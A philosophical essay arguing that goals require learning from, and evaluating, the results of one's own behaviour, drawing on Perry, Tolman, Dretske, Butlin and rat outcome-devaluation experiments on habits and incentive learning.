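The naturalist George Romanes made learning the test of whether an animal has a mind. In the passage from *Animal Intelligence* (1882) reprinted as *Romanes on the Psychological Criteria for Mind*, he begins with movements that only look intentional. If a man's broken back cuts the nerve connection between his legs and his brain, his feet will still draw away when tickled, though he feels nothing. This reflex can suit the circumstances as well as a choice would, so Romanes asked instead whether the organism learns "to make new adjustments, or to modify old ones" from the results of its own experience. If it does, he argued, reflexes cannot be the whole explanation, because heredity could not have provided in advance for changes to its own machinery during one individual's life.

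Heredity can't provide for each change in advance, but it can provide *L*, the way experience makes changes, and *L* may be as mechanical as any reflex. So learning doesn't show that anything non-mechanical is involved. Romanes was also looking for evidence of consciousness and choice, which is a different project from saying what a purpose is.

The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry took up the second project. In the 1917 paper where he discussed thermostats, Perry summed up automatic adjustment as E + R = C, where a change in the environment (*E*) and the system's response (*R*) together give a constant outcome (*C*). A heated house fits this formula, and so does a bird that flies south before the winter, except that the bird's journey offsets a whole season's changes and has to start early. In both cases, anyone who knows the rule and the stimulus can work out the response. The outcome is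 the same every time, so it can't be what decides whether the response occurs. Perry thought we can say that a creature does something because of the result only if it acts when the result turns out one way and not when it turns out another.

He thought it more useful to keep words like "good" and "purpose" for adjustments that can change, though he did not think it was nonsense to call a thermostat's set temperature good or to say that a plant's growth has a purpose. In 1918 he published a second paper, *Docility and Purpose*, using "docility" in its old sense of teachability.

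The standard example came from the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who shut hungry kittens in cages with food outside. A kitten would claw, bite and squeeze at everything for eight or ten minutes until it happened to catch a loop of wire or lift a latch that opened the door. Over repeated trials it got out sooner. Perry considered this purposive because the kitten came to select the successful act and drop the others.

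In *Instinct and Purpose*, Tolman thought that Perry was asking for too much, because a cat that never got any faster at escaping would still hit about in order to get out. On his account, hunger sets up a "determining adjustment", which makes the cat ready for a range of acts. The acts vary, and the readiness lasts until one of them leads to food and the hunger goes. If the cat becomes frightened and hides, or collapses from exhaustion, it has stopped trying but has not achieved its purpose.

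He found the same pattern in a Brazilian bird building a nest in a zoo. It bit at the air and at the bars of its cage, threw sticks out of the nest, and pulled out many more when it tugged at one tangled twig. It still ended up with a neat nest. So Tolman did not think unlearned behaviour had to be rigid or purposeless.

But Tolman's definition also covers behaviour that looks much less purposive than the cat's. Woodlice walk about and turn at random in dry air, and they slow down or stop where it is damp. Dryness sets off varied movements, which continue until one of them takes the woodlouse somewhere damp. This is enough to meet Tolman's definition, yet the effect of dry air on walking can explain all of it. His early view also implies, oddly, that learning might tend to remove purposes. He thought the determining adjustment existed to account for variable behaviour, so it might fade away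 once a habit had fixed the animal's movements.

Tolman later moved closer to Perry, whose introductory philosophy course he had taken at Harvard. In *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), he defined purpose by persistence together with docility. As Irwin points out in a review of the book, this definition is still broad, since even *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, was supposed to meet it. In *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964), Ritchie credits Tolman as the first to see that understanding animal behaviour requires concepts of purpose and knowledge that can be studied experimentally. Perry deserves some of that credit, because his requirement that the action vary with the result already outlines an experiment, though he did not run one himself.

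### Dretske's wiring and Dennett's creatures

When someone reaches out to switch on a computer, neurophysiology can presumably explain why the arm moves. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, asks what is then left for the person's reasons to explain. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to answer this in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) by distinguishing two kinds of cause. Pressing a doorbell is a triggering cause, which explains why the bell is ringing now. The electrician's work is a structuring cause, which explains why pressing that button rings a bell and doesn't, say, open the garage. Dretske thought learning could be a structuring cause, and that this gave reasons something to explain.

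Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Some state of the bird's visual system regularly occurs when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at various things, the red pellets taste good, and the visual state comes to cause pecking, partly because it occurs when red pellets are in view. If it had occurred with gravel instead, the bird would not have learned to peck in response to it. Dretske concluded that the state now represents red pellets, and that when it causes pecking, the bird's thought governs what it does.

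In "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), Dretske contrasted such animals with the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Red flowers attract hummingbirds, and when the hummingbirds leave, paler flowers attract the hawkmoths that remain. Some state inside the plant must track the season and cause the change, but the individual plant never learned to connect the two. Dretske therefore denied that the plant changed colour for a reason.

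In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Daniel Dennett approaches learning through evolution. He begins with Darwinian creatures, whose responses are fixed at birth. Natural selection keeps the designs that happen to work. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try various responses and repeat those that bring a reward. This works well unless an early mistake kills them. Popperian creatures reduce that danger by trying out actions in their heads first. Dennett took the name from the philosopher Karl Popper, who remarked that foresight lets our hypotheses die in our place.

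Tolman had described something very like a Popperian creature in 1920. A man trapped in a burning hotel may rush about like the cat in its cage, or he may stop, see a door, and picture the corridor behind it, the stairs at the end, and the street beyond. He acts once the imagined sequence reaches the street. If it reaches a dead end, he returns in his mind to where he started and imagines going through another door.

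This also helps explain how people can pursue something no one has ever had. The man may never have escaped from a fire, but he has learned where corridors and stairs usually lead, and he combines what he has learned in a new order. A mathematician looking for a new proof has likewise seen many steps succeed or fail in other proofs. This explains how the mathematician can find new ways to reach a goal, but not yet how anyone comes to want a result that has never rewarded them.

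### An argument from results

Perry's point about results and Dretske's about individual learning combine into an argument for the learning condition:

1. What evolution or a designer installed explains a fixed response.
2. What such responses brought about earlier in this individual's life partly explains a learned response.
3. Explanation by results is what goal talk adds to causal talk.
4. So learners have goals of their own in a way that fixed responders do not.

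The obvious objection is that evolution also shapes behaviour according to its results. Scarlet gilias change colour because plants that did so left more offspring. Dennett raised a version of this objection against Dretske in 1991, asking why learning had to set up the connection between a creature's circumstances and its behaviour when evolution or design could do it equally well. Butlin replies that without the learning requirement, thermostats and scarlet gilias would count as agents. He admits that this reply is unsatisfying. It will only persuade someone who already agrees that thermostats and gilias are not agents.

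One could say instead that selection explains facts about populations, not about individuals. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this in 1984 with a classroom whose pupils all read at a certain level because the school admitted no one else. The admissions policy explains why the room contains only such readers, but not why any particular child can read that well, which depends on how that child learned. Similarly, selection explains why so many plants change colour, while genes and growth explain why a particular plant does.

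The philosopher Karen Neander objected that natural selection does more than admit and reject. When selection makes one useful trait common, a further useful change is more likely to arise in an organism that already has that trait. Selection therefore helps to explain how complicated traits arise. Her objection weakens the comparison with the classroom, and it seems right about traits like the eye, which no single mutation could produce.

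Even if Neander is right, the results that explain the scarlet gilia's behaviour are still results that its ancestors had. The plant will turn pale even if the hummingbirds stay late one year, whereas the bird will stop eating red pellets if they start to taste foul. Explaining the bird's pecking by its results therefore lets us predict what that same bird will do when the results change, while the corresponding explanation of the plant at best lets us predict something about later generations. This is a good reason to treat learned behaviour differently. The plant may still have a goal in some sense, but its behaviour does not adjust to the results for that plant.

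The claim about learned responses also needs narrowing. Butlin tests Dretske's theory on AlexNet, a program that sorts images into a thousand categories. During training, the program assigned probabilities to the categories, received the correct label, and adjusted its internal connections to make that label more likely next time. A pattern of activity that occurs with pictures of pandas came to cause the output "panda", partly because of that correlation. This meets Dretske's conditions, yet the program doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its outputs had no effect on which picture came next, and because training supplied the right answer, it didn't have to learn what different answers led to.

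Butlin therefore requires learning that is sensitive to what an output makes possible later. His example of a system that meets this requirement is a program that learned to play video games using the score as feedback. A move that earned no points could still become more likely if it led to a position where points were available. A robot programmed to run efficiently through one particular maze also takes steps that make later steps possible, but it does not meet the requirement because it has learned nothing.

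The requirement may be too strict. Butlin denies that a system is an agent if it learns only which of several choices brings the most reward while nothing else in its situation changes. A very simple bird, for which pellets just appear, might learn only that red ones taste better than green ones. Its choice of pellet doesn't affect what appears next, so by Butlin's standard it would not be an agent. Yet it would eat red pellets because of what eating them has been like. Real birds easily meet the standard, since they can also learn to go somewhere to find food. For the argument from results, it should be enough that the results of the bird's own choices change its later ones.

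Explanations by results, which goal talk is said to add, also apply where there is no goal. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a leak in a gas hose that knocks out anyone who comes to mend it. The leak persists because of what it does, but nobody would say that it is trying to survive. A heart is also there because of what it does, and it has a function but no goal. For Butlin, a goal belongs to a whole system that interacts with its surroundings, so goal talk has to add an explanation of a whole creature's behaviour by its results. With this change the argument still distinguishes the cat from the scarlet gilia, but it gives less independent support to the learning condition, since one could require that the behaviour be a whole creature's without requiring that it be learned.

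### Newborns, lost learning and duplicates

Newborn rabbits have only a few minutes a day to feed. A substance in their mother's milk sets off a rapid search for the nipple, even in pups that have never sucked. It seems natural to say that a pup on its first day is looking for milk, though it has not yet learned to.

Part of this objection fails because the learning condition does not require a creature to learn what to want. Hunger can be inborn while the ways of satisfying it are learned, as they were for Thorndike's kittens. Rabbit pups also learn quickly. If experimenters present a new smell together with the substance from the milk, one experience can be enough to make the pups search when they meet the new smell alone. But the objection still applies to a pup's first search, which happens before it has learned anything about feeding.

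An animal may still have goals after it has stopped learning. In 1989 the neuroscientist Richard Morris reported that a drug which blocks one type of receptor in the brain made it hard for rats to learn the location of a hidden platform in a pool. Rats that had learned the location before getting the drug could still swim to it. The drug does not stop every kind of learning, but we can imagine one that does. A rat that could never learn anything again would still seem to want to get out of the water. Butlin likewise counts a computer system as an agent even if its engineers stop its learning after training, because it still produces outputs because of what it learned.

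In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a creature with no past. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of him, which walks home and greets his friends. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the copy as a challenge to Dretske and other philosophers who hold that the content of a mental state depends on its history. A rat would do as well for the present question. If an exact copy of a hungry, trained rat appeared beside a lever and pressed it, nothing that lever-pressing had led to in the copy's life could explain the press, because the copy would never have pressed a lever before.

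Butlin accepts that such a copy would not be an agent straight away. He says the same of a program that has learned, from a record of correct moves, to reproduce everything a skilled game-playing program does. He also considers the rival view that an action depends on reasoning at the time, which would count a copied man as an agent if he was working out how to escape from the hotel. He objects that this view gives no way to distinguish AlexNet from the skilled game-playing program, since neither reasons much before it produces an output. This objection won't persuade someone who doubts that the skilled program is an agent.

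If the learning condition requires a present capacity to learn, the rabbit pup and the copied rat meet it, but a rat that has lost all ability to learn does not. If it requires a history of learning, that rat meets it, but the pup and the copy do not until they have learned something. A history alone is not enough for the argument from results, because an animal might have forgotten everything it learned, so that its past learning affects nothing it now does. The argument supports requiring that some of the creature's behaviour occur partly because of what such behaviour led to earlier in its own life.

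This is the best reading of the condition, because it is the only one of the three the argument supports. A rat that can no longer learn still meets it. The capacity to learn remains the practical thing to test in a species, because an animal that could never learn can't have any behaviour of this kind.

The drawback of this reading is that the rabbit pup has no goal during its first search and acquires one soon afterwards, perhaps without looking any different. The copied rat also has no goal until its own presses have brought it some food. The copy is too strange a case to worry about much, but newborn animals are common. Anyone who finds it absurd that a pup could acquire a goal between its first meal and its second should prefer the capacity reading, but will need a different argument for it, because the first search has no earlier results that could explain it.

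Something can also learn from results even though few people would credit it with a goal. In 1998 James Grau and colleagues reported experiments on rats whose spinal cords they had cut, so that the brain no longer received signals from the hind legs. One of these legs got a shock whenever it hung down. Over time it stayed up for longer and so received fewer shocks. Other rats got shocks at the same moments as the first rats, regardless of the leg's position, and their legs did not learn to stay up. The lower part of the cord had therefore learned from the consequences of the leg's position, although Romanes had used this kind of body as his example of a mere reflex.

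## Evaluating consequences

By "evaluating" a consequence, most people mean more than that the consequence changes later behaviour. If the word meant only that, the severed spinal cords in Grau's experiment would have evaluated the shocks, and the evaluation condition would be very easy to meet. Psychologists and philosophers use the word for three different processes, and an animal could have one of them without the others.

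Thorndike explained his kittens' progress by proposing that when something satisfying follows a response, the connection between the situation and the response grows stronger, so the animal responds that way more readily the next time. The food outside the cage helps build this connection, but the connection contains no information about food. A kitten that learned only this way would claw the loop when it saw the cage, without expecting anything in particular.

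An animal might also keep a *stored value* for each action, a running estimate of how well the action has turned out. It can then choose the action with the highest value. The estimate still doesn't record what the action led to, so pressing a lever that gave food and pressing one that gave water could have the same value.

Or an animal might evaluate an *expected outcome* by recalling what the action leads to and judging how good that would be now. This is how someone who isn't thirsty walks past a drinking fountain, even though drinking from it has always been pleasant.

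### A lever worth 0.875

Suppose the value *V* of pressing a lever starts at 0 for a hungry rat, and each food pellet is worth *r* = 1. After every press, the value moves halfway towards what the rat has just received:

V ← V + 0.5(r − V)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, meaning how much better or worse the press turned out than the stored value. The first pellet raises *V* to 0.5, the second to 0.75, and the third to 0.875. After *n* pellets, *V* is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. Each pellet is less of a surprise than the one before, so it raises *V* by less.

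Now someone moves the rat to another cage, feeds it the same pellets there, and makes it ill. The pellets now repel it, so let them be worth −1. The lever's stored value is still 0.875, because the rule changes *V* only after a press and the rat hasn't pressed since. When it returns to the lever, it will press as before. If a pellet then arrives, the value drops to 0.875 + 0.5(−1 − 0.875), or about −0.06. A rat that relies on stored values can learn of the change quickly, but only by pressing and getting a pellet it now dislikes.

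A rat that judges the expected outcome separately tracks how strongly it expects a press to bring a pellet (*p*) and how good a pellet is now (*u*). The press is worth *p* × *u*. The illness in the other cage lowers *u*, and therefore *p* × *u*, so the rat stops pressing at once.

To tell which kind of rat they have, experimenters must test it without food, because a single bad pellet would correct the stored value. But any rat presses less when food stops coming. Suppose that *p* was also 0.875 after training and that each unrewarded press halves both *V* and *p*. The worth of pressing then changes as follows.

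| How the rat evaluates | Food | Start of test | After one press | After two presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | Still good | 0.875 | 0.438 | 0.219 |
| Stored value | Repellent | 0.875 | 0.438 | 0.219 |
| Expected outcome | Still good | 0.875 | 0.438 | 0.219 |
| Expected outcome | Repellent | −0.875 | No press | No press |

Experimenters need to compare pressing during such a test with that of rats whose food is still good, because a drop in pressing alone shows nothing. Only a rat that judges the expected outcome will press less than the comparison rats from the start.

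Researchers who build mathematical models of learning call choice by stored values "model-free" and choice by looking ahead to outcomes "model-based". *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* points out that these terms are often confused, and that some writers equate model-free control with links between stimuli and responses. The two differ because a stored value lets an animal compare two actions it has never had to choose between, whereas a link strengthened by past reward only makes one of them more likely.

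### Poisoned food

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment that tests this. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind regardless of what they did. Adams and Dickinson then gave each rat one of the two foods, followed by an injection that made it ill, until it refused to eat that food. For some rats this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for the others it was the free food, so both groups had been ill and had come to dislike one food. When the lever no longer produced any food, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the others.

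Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation. Neither strengthening nor a stored value for pressing easily explains the result, because no press had ever led to illness or a bad taste. The rats seem to have combined two things they learned at different times: that pressing brought this food and that this food was now bad.

The rats did not stop pressing altogether, though. Butterfill (2022), in *Lecture 02*, asks why they went on at all if they were pressing for the food, and why they pressed less if they were not. He answers that two processes can guide one action at the same time. One depends on the outcome and its present value, while the other is a learned link between the situation and the response. Strictly speaking, then, "goal-directed" and "habitual" describe the processes behind an action, not the action itself.

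Dickinson later worked with Bernard Balleine on how the food's new value affects the rat's decision to press. They considered two possibilities. Illness might make the food a warning sign of more illness, in which case one bad experience should be enough to reduce pressing. Or the rat might learn that the food is bad only when it encounters the food again and feels its new reaction to it. Similarly, someone who got food poisoning from oysters may order them a month later and discover only when the plate arrives that they can't face them.

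To decide between these, they trained thirsty rats to press for a sugar solution in a single session. Some rats received the injection straight away, and others after a delay long enough to prevent an aversion. Half of each group then drank the sugar solution again, while the other half got water. According to a passage from their 1991 paper, quoted in *Two Kinds of Motivational State*, the illness changed the rats' pressing only if they had also tasted the solution again. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning.

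Hunger and fullness work in much the same way. Rats that learned to press for pellets while hungry keep pressing at the same rate when full, unless they have eaten those pellets while full before. Thirst also worked this way in the rats that had learned one action for pellets and another for sugar solution. *Two Kinds of Motivational State* therefore distinguishes preferences, which learning readily changes, from hunger, thirst and disgust, which it does not.

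So the present value of an outcome, *u* in the calculation above, is a value stored for the food rather than the action. If ten different actions lead to the same pellets, a rat with only action values must try all ten to find out that each has become worthless, while a rat that stores the value of the pellets needs to taste only one pellet.

Evidence from the brain fits this account. In *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, Balleine and Dickinson (2000) damaged rats' insular cortex, a region involved in taste. The rats could still learn to press a lever and pull a chain for food. But when they had just eaten their fill of one food and were tested without food, this affected their choice of action less than it did in undamaged rats. When the test provided food, they behaved normally. The damage apparently left their reaction to food intact but made it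 hard for them to remember how good a food was.

### Two reasons a rat may press less

An experiment by Robert Rescorla seemed to show that incentive learning is unnecessary. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then made them ill once after they ate one of the foods. The rats later worked less for that food, even though they had not tasted it again.

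Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, suggest that the apparatus explains the difference. In Balleine and Dickinson's cages, a rat had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the food. Illness had always reduced panel pushing, the last step, even without a second taste. Rescorla's cages had no panel, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last step before the food.

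Sixteen thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as a chain pull followed by a lever press. After training with water, the rats had one session in which the sequence earned sugar solution. Eight rats then received an injection that made them ill immediately after the session, and the other eight received it six hours later. In a test without rewards the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the other group but the first action just as often. In another experiment, some rats drank the sugar solution again before the test. This reduced the first action and made no difference to the second.

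When the sugar solution returned in a later session, the rats with the aversion quickly cut back on both actions. The first action was therefore sensitive to the change, but it had depended on an estimate that the rats had not yet corrected.

The action nearest the food seems to respond to something more like attraction. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal directed action*, distinguish two ways a bodily state can affect what an animal does. It can change whether signs of food attract or repel the animal, even if the animal has never experienced the food in that state. It can also change how much the animal values the outcome it works for, but only if the animal has already experienced that outcome in that state.

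In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported an experiment that shows how strong this attraction can be. Rats first learned to avoid a lever whose appearance signaled a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted salt in their new condition. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* compares this with the lever-pressing results because the two seem to contradict each other. But the rats in the salt experiment did not have to do anything to get the salt. They reacted to a sign of it, which is the kind of effect that Dickinson and Balleine's first process would produce.

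A creature's need can thus change what attracts the creature before it changes what the creature works for. A rat that performs an action less after devaluation may therefore not meet the evaluation condition, since it may only have come to find the sight of the feeder unpleasant. Actions further from the reward provide better evidence that the rat is evaluating their consequences.

### Habits

In 1982 Adams gave rats either 100 or 500 rewarded lever presses, then made the food aversive to some of them. After 100 presses, these rats pressed less in the test than rats whose food was still good, but after 500 they pressed as often as their controls. The longer training seemed to have produced a habit, a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's present value.

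Dickinson argued in 1985 that the cause was the steady rate of pressing that develops with training, rather than the number of presses itself. Early in training, a rat's rate varies, and it gets more food when it presses quickly. After long training it presses at a steady rate, so it no longer notices that its pressing makes a difference.

Dickinson's explanation also predicts that some reward schedules will produce habits sooner than others. Suppose one press in ten produces a pellet. A rat that presses 20 times a minute earns 2 pellets a minute, and one that presses 40 times earns 4. Now suppose instead that a pellet becomes available, on average, 30 seconds after the rat collects the last one, and the next press releases it. A rat that presses 20 times a minute at random moments takes another 3 seconds on average to release the pellet, so it earns about 1.8 pellets a minute. Doubling its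 presses raises this only to 1.9. Rats trained on the first schedule are usually more sensitive to devaluation than rats trained on the second, as predicted.

*Training Effects* describes a similar experiment with three- and four-year-olds by Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011). One group of children could always choose between two actions, each of which played a different video clip. The other group performed both actions equally often but had only one available at a time. The experimenters then showed the children one clip until they were tired of it. When both actions were available, the children who had always had a choice preferred the action that played the other clip, while the rest chose the two equally often. Having a choice seems to help children keep taking an action's results into account, even when the amount of practice is the same.

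A response that looks like a habit can instead reflect an outdated judgment of the outcome. A rat trained for a long time while hungry has a lot of experience of how good pellets are in that state. When full, it may keep pressing even after eating a few pellets, but press less once it has eaten more of them while full. Apparently it was still working for the pellets and needed more evidence to revise its judgment. Before calling a response a habit, an experimenter should therefore check that the animal has revised its judgment of the outcome.

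#### The difficulty of making habits in people

Human beings clearly have habits. Butterfill cites a study by David Neal and colleagues in which cinema-goers received stale popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate more of it than people who usually didn't, even though they disliked it. But researchers have had trouble producing habits in the laboratory by practice alone.

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi, Balleine and John O'Doherty reported that longer training made people's behaviour more habitual. Volunteers pressed buttons for two snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five experiments that failed to show this effect of longer training. Two tried to repeat the 2009 experiment,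 two used a task in which people avoided something unpleasant, and one used a task in which people had to hold back responses that no longer earned anything worth having. In 2022, four laboratories that had agreed on their methods beforehand also found no overall effect of longer training.

People in these experiments may notice that the outcome has changed and decide to stop. Robert Hardwick and colleagues found support for this in 2019 by limiting the time people had to decide. Volunteers practised pressing particular keys for particular symbols, then learned different keys for some of the symbols. They used the new keys when they could take their time, but those who had practised for days often pressed the old ones when they had to respond within a fraction of a second. They had formed habits, but usually overrode them when they had time to think.

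The devaluation test measures which process controls behaviour during the test, and people have plenty of opportunity to use judgment, so the failures in people don't show that human behaviour is always goal-directed. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* sensibly recommends drawing conclusions only about what an experiment changed. For example, an animal that ignores the outcome's new value might still notice that its action no longer causes the outcome.

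#### Habits that need no reward

So far the explanation of habits has assumed that reward builds them. An alternative is that animals come to repeat whatever they have often done. Let *H* be the strength of a habit and let *a* be 1 whenever the animal performs the action:

H ← H + 0.5(a − H)

*H* rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three performances, just as *V* did over three pellets, but the formula for *H* has no term for pellets. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig developed a theory of this kind in their 2019 paper *Habits without values*.

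In 2025, Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported evidence for such a process in mice. The mice learned to go left or right depending on a sound. In one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, dopamine release tracked how far the animal's action differed from what it usually did after that sound, rather than how good the result was. The researchers concluded that this signal helps make consistent behaviour automatic, alongside the better-known dopamine signals for reward.

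If this is right, evaluation may shape a habit only indirectly. The mouse often goes left because going left has brought rewards, and the repetition then makes it automatic. Most habits would still result from earlier evaluations, but an animal could also acquire one by repeating an action without any reward.

### Dickinson's two criteria

In a 2001 paper, Dickinson proposed two tests for whether an action is goal-directed. As Okasha explains, the goal criterion requires the action to depend on whether its outcome is "currently a goal for the animal". This would be circular as a definition of a goal, but devaluation gives it independent content, because experimenters can check whether a rat still wants the food by offering it some. The instrumental criterion requires the action to depend on the causal relation between the action and the outcome. If food stops coming from one action and starts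 coming from another, the animal must be able to learn this.

Experimenters usually test the second criterion by weakening the link between action and outcome. Suppose that a press in any second brings food with a probability of 0.05, and that doing nothing brings none. The press makes a difference of

0.05 − 0 = 0.05

If the experimenter now also gives free food with a probability of 0.05 in every second without a press, the difference becomes 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. Food is as likely to follow a press as it was before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. Rats press less under these conditions.

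This alone does not prove that they understand what pressing causes, because a rat with only stored values would also press less once waiting had become as good as pressing. Balleine and Dickinson's more telling version, published in 1998, used a lever and a chain, one of which earned sugar solution and the other pellets. When one reward also came free, the rats cut back more on the action that earned it than on the other. Free food should make waiting more attractive compared with either action, so a rat that knew only the two actions' values would have had no reason to single one out. The rats must have known which action brought which reward.

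Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff (1995) and Peter Carruthers (2004) objected that the causal requirement is too strict, and Okasha agrees. An animal that can learn how rewards depend on its actions can reason roughly as follows: "if I did this, I would get that". He thinks an animal can act on something like a belief and something like a desire without being able to reason this way. He would require only behaviour so flexible and complex that it can't be explained without beliefs and desires, though he admits that this criterion is vaguer.

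In 1986 Wayne Hershberger described an experiment with chicks whose food bowl moved away twice as fast as they ran towards it. If they ran away from it, the bowl followed and caught up with them. The chicks kept chasing it. Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson took such behaviour to show that approaching food isn't goal-directed in their sense, because the chicks could not adjust their approach to its effects.

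A chick's failure to learn one strange causal relation doesn't show that it lacks a goal. The chick may want food but be unable to give up the assumption that walking towards a thing brings it closer, which is always true outside Hershberger's apparatus. People who try to ride a bicycle with reversed steering also keep turning the handlebars the wrong way and falling off, and nobody concludes that they don't want to reach the end of the street.

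The requirement does, however, rightly exclude the pigeons that pecked at a lit key even though pecking cancelled their grain. They were attracted by a sign of food, and pecking was not their means of getting it. If they pecked less after losing their appetite for grain, they would meet the goal criterion even though they weren't pecking in order to eat. A weaker causal requirement, that the animal must sometimes behave as it does because such behaviour has brought about the outcome, would exclude these pigeons but not the chicks. The learning condition already contains this requirement, which an animal can meet without being able to relearn every causal relation an experimenter can invent.

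### Whether a habit has a goal

William James described absent-minded people who go to the bedroom to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another, and end up in bed. They have learned to get undressed in the evening, and going to bed afterwards has no doubt been pleasant on many nights. But going to bed was not their goal that evening. The first steps set off the rest, although the people didn't want the outcome.

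The overtrained rat is in a similar position when it presses for food it would refuse. A follower of Dretske might say that the press is still for food, since the rat presses now because pressing brought food in the past. That history gives the press something very like a function, but it does not show that the rat is trying to get food. Someone who thought it was would wrongly predict that the rat would eat the food when it came.

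So a creature can meet the evaluation condition even if some of what it does has no goal. The rat registers consequences as better or worse, and its earlier evaluations produced the press, but the press itself may now have no goal. Most habits are less isolated than this. A driver may turn left automatically on her way to work, but the trip still has a goal. If she turns left on a Saturday when she meant to go to the beach, only the habit explains the turn.

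Butterfill considers a related possibility about human action, that habitual processes as well as intentions should count as its causes. Many philosophers think that what a person does, as opposed to what merely happens to her, must be caused in the right way by an intention. But habits can run counter to a person's intentions, and eating stale popcorn out of habit is still something she does. Counting habitual processes as causes of action would make habits actions without making them goal-directed, which seems to be the right way to describe eating the popcorn.

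A creature that had only stored values is a harder case. It would learn from its own results, give up actions that turned out badly, and choose between alternatives. Butlin, whose video-game program works in roughly this way, would be willing to call such a system an agent. Yet a value of 0.875 for the lever does not show whether the creature is after food, water or warmth, because both the value and the pressing would be the same in each case.

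The best reason to ask for more than stored values is that if a creature judges expected outcomes, experimenters can find out which goal it has. Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole might have been waiting for a mouse or for a bird. Experimenters could turn the cat against the taste of mice and then let it taste one again. If it then left the mousehole alone, that would suggest it had been waiting for a mouse, whereas if it did so only after losing its taste for birds, that would suggest a bird. Neither animal has to appear for the test to work. The test would not distinguish a cat that wanted a mouse from one that wanted mouse-flavoured food, but further tests could.

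The evaluation condition is therefore best read as requiring that some of the creature's behaviour depend on how good it expects the outcome to be. On present evidence, this excludes the spinal cord, because strengthening alone can explain Grau's experiment. It includes the 1981 rats and the 1991 rats that had been ill but had not tasted the sugar again. Those 1991 rats had a goal but were wrong about its value, because the sugar they were pursuing would disgust them when they got it.

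### Schroeder's theory of desire

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder makes reward learning the essence of wanting. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he observes that people associate desire with three things: desires move us to act, their satisfaction pleases us, and what we desire is a reward for us. He argues that only the last is essential. On his account, to want something for its own sake is for one's perception or thought of it to count as a reward, which it does if it helps produce the signal that drives reward learning. He identifies this signal in humans with a release of dopamine.

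On Schroeder's theory, a desire need not lead to action. Galen Strawson imagined Weather Watchers, creatures that are rooted to the ground and hope for certain kinds of weather but can't influence it or even try to. If thoughts of sunshine produce the right learning signal in them, Schroeder can say that they want sunshine. They would not have sunshine as a goal in the ordinary sense, since they can't act to bring it about. Schroeder's theory is about evaluation, so a defender of the learning-and-evaluation account of goals would have to add behaviour to it.

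For the overtrained rat, Schroeder's theory gives the same result as Dickinson's test. Food that disgusts the rat does not reward it, so the rat doesn't want the food, and its pressing must have another cause. The rats that had been ill and had not yet tasted the sugar again are a harder case, because they still worked for the sugar even though its taste would no longer reward them. Whether they wanted it depends on whether the thought of sugar, as opposed to its taste, could still produce a reward signal, and the pressing alone doesn't show whether it could.

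In *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017), Butlin uses incentive learning to argue against Schroeder's theory of desire. On that theory it is natural to treat hunger as a desire for food, because hunger makes food rewarding. But a newly hungry rat does not work harder for a food it has never eaten while hungry. Butlin concludes that desires stand between drives such as hunger and the actions that satisfy them. This seems right, at least about goals. Hunger gives the rat a way to find out what is good for it to eat, and by finding out that a particular food is good, the rat acquires the goal of getting it.

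Schroeder's theory also seems to imply that a creature that lost all capacity to learn from reward would lose its desires. On this view, a rat that could never learn again but still swam to the platform would want nothing, even though it would look as if it wanted to get out of the water. Someone who finds this hard to believe can still hold that reward learning helps explain how desires arise, but deny that a desire consists in it.

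#### Wanting what has never been rewarding

People often think that things reward us because we want them, and not the other way round. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, collect evidence for this view. Runners' satisfaction after a marathon depends on the time they aimed for. People can also value a new, otherwise neutral outcome as soon as it serves one of their goals, and then learn from reaching it as they would from a reward.

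Schroeder could reply that he is defining desire, not making a claim about what comes first. When a runner sets herself the goal of finishing in under four hours, finishing in that time becomes a reward for her, and on his view this is the same thing as her coming to want it. That answers the complaint about order, but it doesn't explain why she set herself that goal rather than another.

In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) define a goal as a set of states of the world that an agent desires to achieve by its own action. They propose that goals summarise what a lower-level system of rewards already favours, and prove that any reward function can be rewritten, in part, as the distance between a goal and the outcome of an action. Suppose, as a simple case, that a cat's reward depends only on its distance *x* in metres from a fire and equals −(3 − x)². The reward is greatest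 at three metres, so one can describe the cat as having the goal of lying three metres from the fire.

Such a summary may be useful to the cat, which would only have to remember one distance. But the proof applies to every reward function, including that of an animal with nothing but stored values, so the fact that a reward can be rewritten as a goal does not show that the animal uses the goal. Only a test like devaluation can show whether the animal uses the summary when it acts.

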